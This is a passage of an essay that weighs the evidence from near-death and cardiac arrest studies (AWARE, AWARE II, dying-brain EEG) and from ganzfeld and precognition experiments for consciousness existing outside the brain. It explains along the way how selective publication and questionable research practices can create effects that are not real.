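Unlike most defenders of a universal mind, Strømme makes a prediction that experimenters could test. Awareness while the brain is inactive, which the transmission theory allows, would be hard to explain on any brain-based view. So would influence between minds that have no physical channel between them. Researchers have looked for such awareness in people whose hearts had stopped, and for such influence in volunteers guessing at hidden pictures.

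### Cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, a person faints within seconds, and the EEG usually goes flat within about 20 seconds. Koch (2023), in *Do not go gently into that good night*, calls this flat EEG a universal sign of deep coma. Yet 10 to 20 per cent of survivors later describe a near-death experience, which may include great calm, a bright light or a review of their life. Some say they watched the doctors from above.

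Sam Parnia, a resuscitation specialist, led two studies to test claims of awareness beyond the brain. For AWARE, published in 2014, staff at 15 hospitals put up shelves with pictures visible only from near the ceiling. For AWARE II, published in 2023, staff at 25 hospitals brought equipment to the patient during resuscitation. A tablet showed one of ten images, and headphones played the names of three fruits.

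| | AWARE | AWARE II |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors | 330 | 53 |
| Survivors interviewed | 140 | 28 |
| Reported some awareness or memory | 55 | 11 |
| Identified a hidden image | 0 | 0 |
| Named the three fruits | not tested | 1 |

AWARE recorded no successes because no one was actually tested. Only two patients recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, and both had collapsed in rooms without a shelf, as had 78 per cent of all the patients. In AWARE II the equipment was in place, but the one success is weak evidence because the fruits were apple, pear and banana, which are among the first that most people would name.

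AWARE II also recorded the EEG during resuscitation. According to *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, organised rhythms appeared in some patients as late as 35 to 60 minutes into chest compressions, although the brain's oxygen reading averaged only 43 per cent. This finding counts against the assumption that the brain is inactive throughout a cardiac arrest. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG recordings, and neither remembered anything, so the study did not match any memory to an EEG recording, flat or active.

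### Activity in the dying brain

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats while recording their EEG. Within 30 seconds, before the EEG went flat, all nine had a surge of gamma activity, the fast rhythms that often accompany conscious perception. This activity was more synchronised across the brain than when the rats were awake.

*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes a similar change in a patient who happened to be connected to an EEG when he died. Borjigin's group then examined recordings from four dying patients who had been taken off ventilators, and reported in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023) that gamma activity rose sharply in two of them, particularly around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. That location is suggestive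 because in 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues stimulated a nearby area in an awake patient, who said she was floating above her bed.

All these patients died, so nobody knows whether they experienced anything. The two who had a surge both had a history of seizures, and scalp muscles can also produce fast signals. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* sets out an exchange about the rat results between Borjigin and Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who has studied near-death experiences for decades. Greyson argued that if the surge caused the experience, nearly every survivor should report one, since every rat had the surge. Borjigin replied that patients differ far more than laboratory rats do, and that many may have the experience and forget it. Both replies are plausible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute because they would explain almost any proportion of survivors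 with memories.

### When the experience happened

A memory does not by itself show when the experience happened. A patient who wakes two days after a cardiac arrest and remembers a tunnel may have had the experience while fainting, during chest compressions, or while regaining consciousness. The patient could be sincere and the memory vivid in any of these cases. The apparent length of the experience does not settle the timing either, since a dream that seems to last an hour may be shorter.

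The brain also has more opportunities to produce such an experience than the phrase "clinical death" implies. Chest compressions restore some blood flow, and *Lapses of the Heart* notes that areas with no flow, low flow and increased flow may exist side by side soon after an arrest. Brain cells also don't die as soon as their activity stops. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* describes recordings from inside the cortex of dying patients, in which activity first shuts down, which may save energy, and some minutes later a wave of depolarisation starts toxic changes in the cells. Even then, prompt resuscitation can reverse the damage.

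In the best-known surgical case, surgeons cooled Pam Reynolds's body and stopped her circulation in 1991 to repair an artery in her brain. She later described the bone saw accurately and repeated a remark by one of the doctors. But the surgeons had used the saw more than two hours before they stopped her circulation, when she was under anaesthetic and her brain still had its blood supply.

Defenders of the reports argue, soundly in principle, that a remembered event in the room can show when the memory formed. The Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel, whose 2001 study found near-death experiences in 62 of 344 resuscitated patients, relayed a nurse's account of a comatose man who later recalled where the nurse had put his dentures during resuscitation. Similarly, one AWARE patient remembered two announcements by an automatic defibrillator, which come about three minutes apart, and Parnia concluded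 that the patient had been aware for some minutes when his brain should not have been working. Greyson adds that these memories are unusually clear and change little over twenty years.

The stability of a memory shows how well someone has kept it, but not when it formed. The markers are better evidence of when it formed, but staff were giving compressions in both cases, and nobody recorded the EEG. Some patients become visibly conscious during compressions, and a patient who could hear a defibrillator could remember it without having a mind outside the brain. Something the patient saw would be stronger evidence than something he heard, if nobody could have told him about it and he could not have guessed it. The hidden images were meant to provide that evidence.

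Some planned heart and aortic operations could provide a cleaner test, because surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation at a known time. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* describes a trial of the AWARE II tablet in such operations. The fruit names start five minutes after the circulation stops and repeat every five minutes for up to 40 minutes. No compressions restore the blood flow during this time, so if a patient named the image, it would be much harder to explain by brain activity. But a flat scalp EEG does not prove that the brain is inactive, because electrodes deep inside it can detect activity that the scalp recording misses.

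### Telepathy in the ganzfeld

The other prediction, which *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?* states cautiously, is that if consciousness is non-local, one person might be able to receive information about another's mental activity from a distance. The main evidence comes from ganzfeld (German for "whole field") experiments. A volunteer reclines under red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and listens to steady noise. In another room, a "sender" concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or film clip. After 15 to 30 minutes, the volunteer tries to pick the target from a set of four, so the hit rate expected from guessing is 25 per cent.

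In 1985 Charles Honorton combined 28 of these studies and found a hit rate of 38 per cent. Critics pointed out flaws in the procedures, and a computerised series that avoided many of them produced a hit rate of 32.2 per cent. *Does Psi Exist?* (Milton and Wiseman, 1999) combined 30 further studies and found no significant effect. The statistician Jessica Utts counted 327 hits in that set's 1,198 trials, or 27.3 per cent, slightly more than chance would usually give.

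The largest analysis, Tressoldi and Storm's *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2024), favours the proponents. It combined 113 results from 1974 to 2020 and found hit rates averaging 6.8 percentage points above chance. Volunteers whom the experimenters had selected, for instance for their creativity, did better than others. But the results varied widely, and an estimate of the median effect was close to zero. Tressoldi and Storm consider the median uninformative because of this variation, but we would also expect a median near zero if most studies found no effect and a minority found large ones.

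### How selective publication creates an effect

Suppose telepathy does not exist and laboratories run 1,000 ganzfeld studies with 40 volunteers each. The average study gets 10 hits, but by luck about 26 studies get 16 or more, which is enough to be statistically significant. If researchers report 70 per cent of the significant studies and 15 per cent of the rest, the proportions a survey found at the University of Edinburgh's parapsychology unit, the published record would consist of about 18 significant studies and 146 others.

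The hit rate in those 164 studies would be about 26.5 per cent. The excess over chance looks trivial, but in some 6,500 trials one that large would arise by luck only about three times in a thousand. Someone who combined the published studies would therefore find strong evidence for an effect that does not exist, even if no researcher had been dishonest.

Selection this mild does not explain a hit rate of 31 per cent. Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, also simulated other practices, using 78 ganzfeld studies published since 1985. An experimenter may, for example, abandon a study that starts badly and call it a pilot, or add a promising pilot to the main results. When these practices were about as common as surveys of psychologists suggest, the simulated hit rate was still about 2.5 points below the observed rate. The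 simulations fitted the data well if the true rate was 27 per cent instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Bierman and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining two points might come from telepathy or from a practice that nobody simulated. Their simulations could also reproduce the data without telepathy, but only if 93 per cent of experimenters published selectively. Against this, parapsychology journals do accept null results, and a 1980 search for unpublished ganzfeld studies found 19 whose results did not differ significantly from the published ones. But there is also evidence from one of these journals that selection matters. According to *Study preregistration*, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* let researchers register their plans in advance from 1976 to 1992. In the registered papers, 8.4 per cent of the statistical tests were significant, compared with about 28 per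 cent in the others.

### Precognition under stricter rules

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In the best known, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer decided at random only after they had chosen. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and found a small overall effect.

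Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the curtain experiment in the Transparent Psi Project. A panel that included Bem, made up of 15 believers in the effect and 14 sceptics, agreed on the method beforehand. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, and the software sent each result straight to a public archive so that nobody could drop an unfavourable session unnoticed. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, followed with three online studies, the second and third much larger.

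| Experiment (chance is 50 per cent) | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem's original | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The Transparent Psi Project had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 51 per cent, so its null result counts strongly against Bem's effect, though it could have missed a rate of 50.2 per cent. Walleczek's group noticed after the first online study that people had done slightly worse than chance, and correctly predicted the same for the second. Luck alone would produce the second study's result about once in 77 attempts. The third study found no effect. Explaining the below-chance scores by saying that people used precognition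 to avoid the erotic pictures would leave a theory that can fit scores above, below or at chance, and so predicts none of them.

Other recent tests have mostly failed. In *Who is calling?*, Stedall and Tressoldi (2025) asked 117 people which of two callers was phoning them, and they were right in 294 of 604 trials, about half. In *Probing Top Performers in a Forced-Choice Clairvoyant Task*, Delorme, Radin and Wahbeh (2026) analysed more than 25 million guesses made online. Runs that ended at a planned length scored at chance, but very short runs that people had chosen to stop scored above it. Clairvoyance isn't needed to explain this, because people who stop after a lucky guess produce short runs with more hits than chance predicts. However, a preregistered ganzfeld test of precognition had a barely significant positive result, with 240 selected volunteers making 72 hits (30 per cent).

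### What a positive result would have to look like

A convincing ganzfeld result would need a hit rate predicted in advance, a fixed number of sessions, and every session counted. If the true rate is 27 per cent, as Bierman's simulations suggest, a study would also need about 2,900 sessions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Bierman's group estimated around 700, which is too low by the standard formula. Several laboratories could share the work, and *Options for Prospective Meta-Analysis and Introduction of Registration-Based Prospective Meta-Analysis* describes a scheme in which they register their studies and the combined analysis before collecting any data. Walleczek's group adds a useful control that replaces the volunteer with a random number generator, which should score at chance.

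Evidence of awareness beyond the brain during cardiac arrest would require a few patients to name images that nobody in the room had seen, shown while recordings detected no brain activity. With ten possible images, one patient would guess correctly one time in ten, but three out of three would do so only one time in a thousand. Only two of the 2,060 arrests in AWARE led to a report of watching the resuscitation, so a study might need several thousand arrests, with the equipment running at every one.

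Either result would be a serious problem for present brain-based views, but it might not support a universal mind. Walleczek and colleagues distinguish detecting an anomaly from identifying its source, and point out that ruling out known errors does not show that a mind was responsible. To look for the source, experimenters could start by moving the sender further away or putting the volunteer behind electromagnetic shielding. If the hit rate fell, that would suggest an unnoticed physical signal. If it stayed the same, there might still be a physical signal that shielding does not stop. Entanglement could not explain the result under existing quantum theory, because it cannot be used to send a message.

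In some ganzfeld studies nobody looks at the target, so a hit could not come from another person's mind. Tressoldi and Storm found an effect about twice as large when there was a sender, but the margins of error overlap so much that there may be no difference. They suggest that such perception would be normal if minds were independent of the brain, and cite idealism, dual-aspect monism and Advaita Vedānta. These theories are quite different, and none predicts a hit rate of 32 per cent rather than 26 or 100.

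Telepathy would be weak evidence about where one mind ends. Two people who talk by telephone share information but remain two subjects, and the same would be true if they needed no telephone. If all minds were one, it would be puzzling that a sender's picture so rarely reached the receiver. If a patient without an active brain correctly described an image seen from near the ceiling, the patient would have had one point of view, in one place, with one person's memories. That sounds more like a separate soul than a universal mind, and something other than an active brain would have to explain what separated it from other minds.
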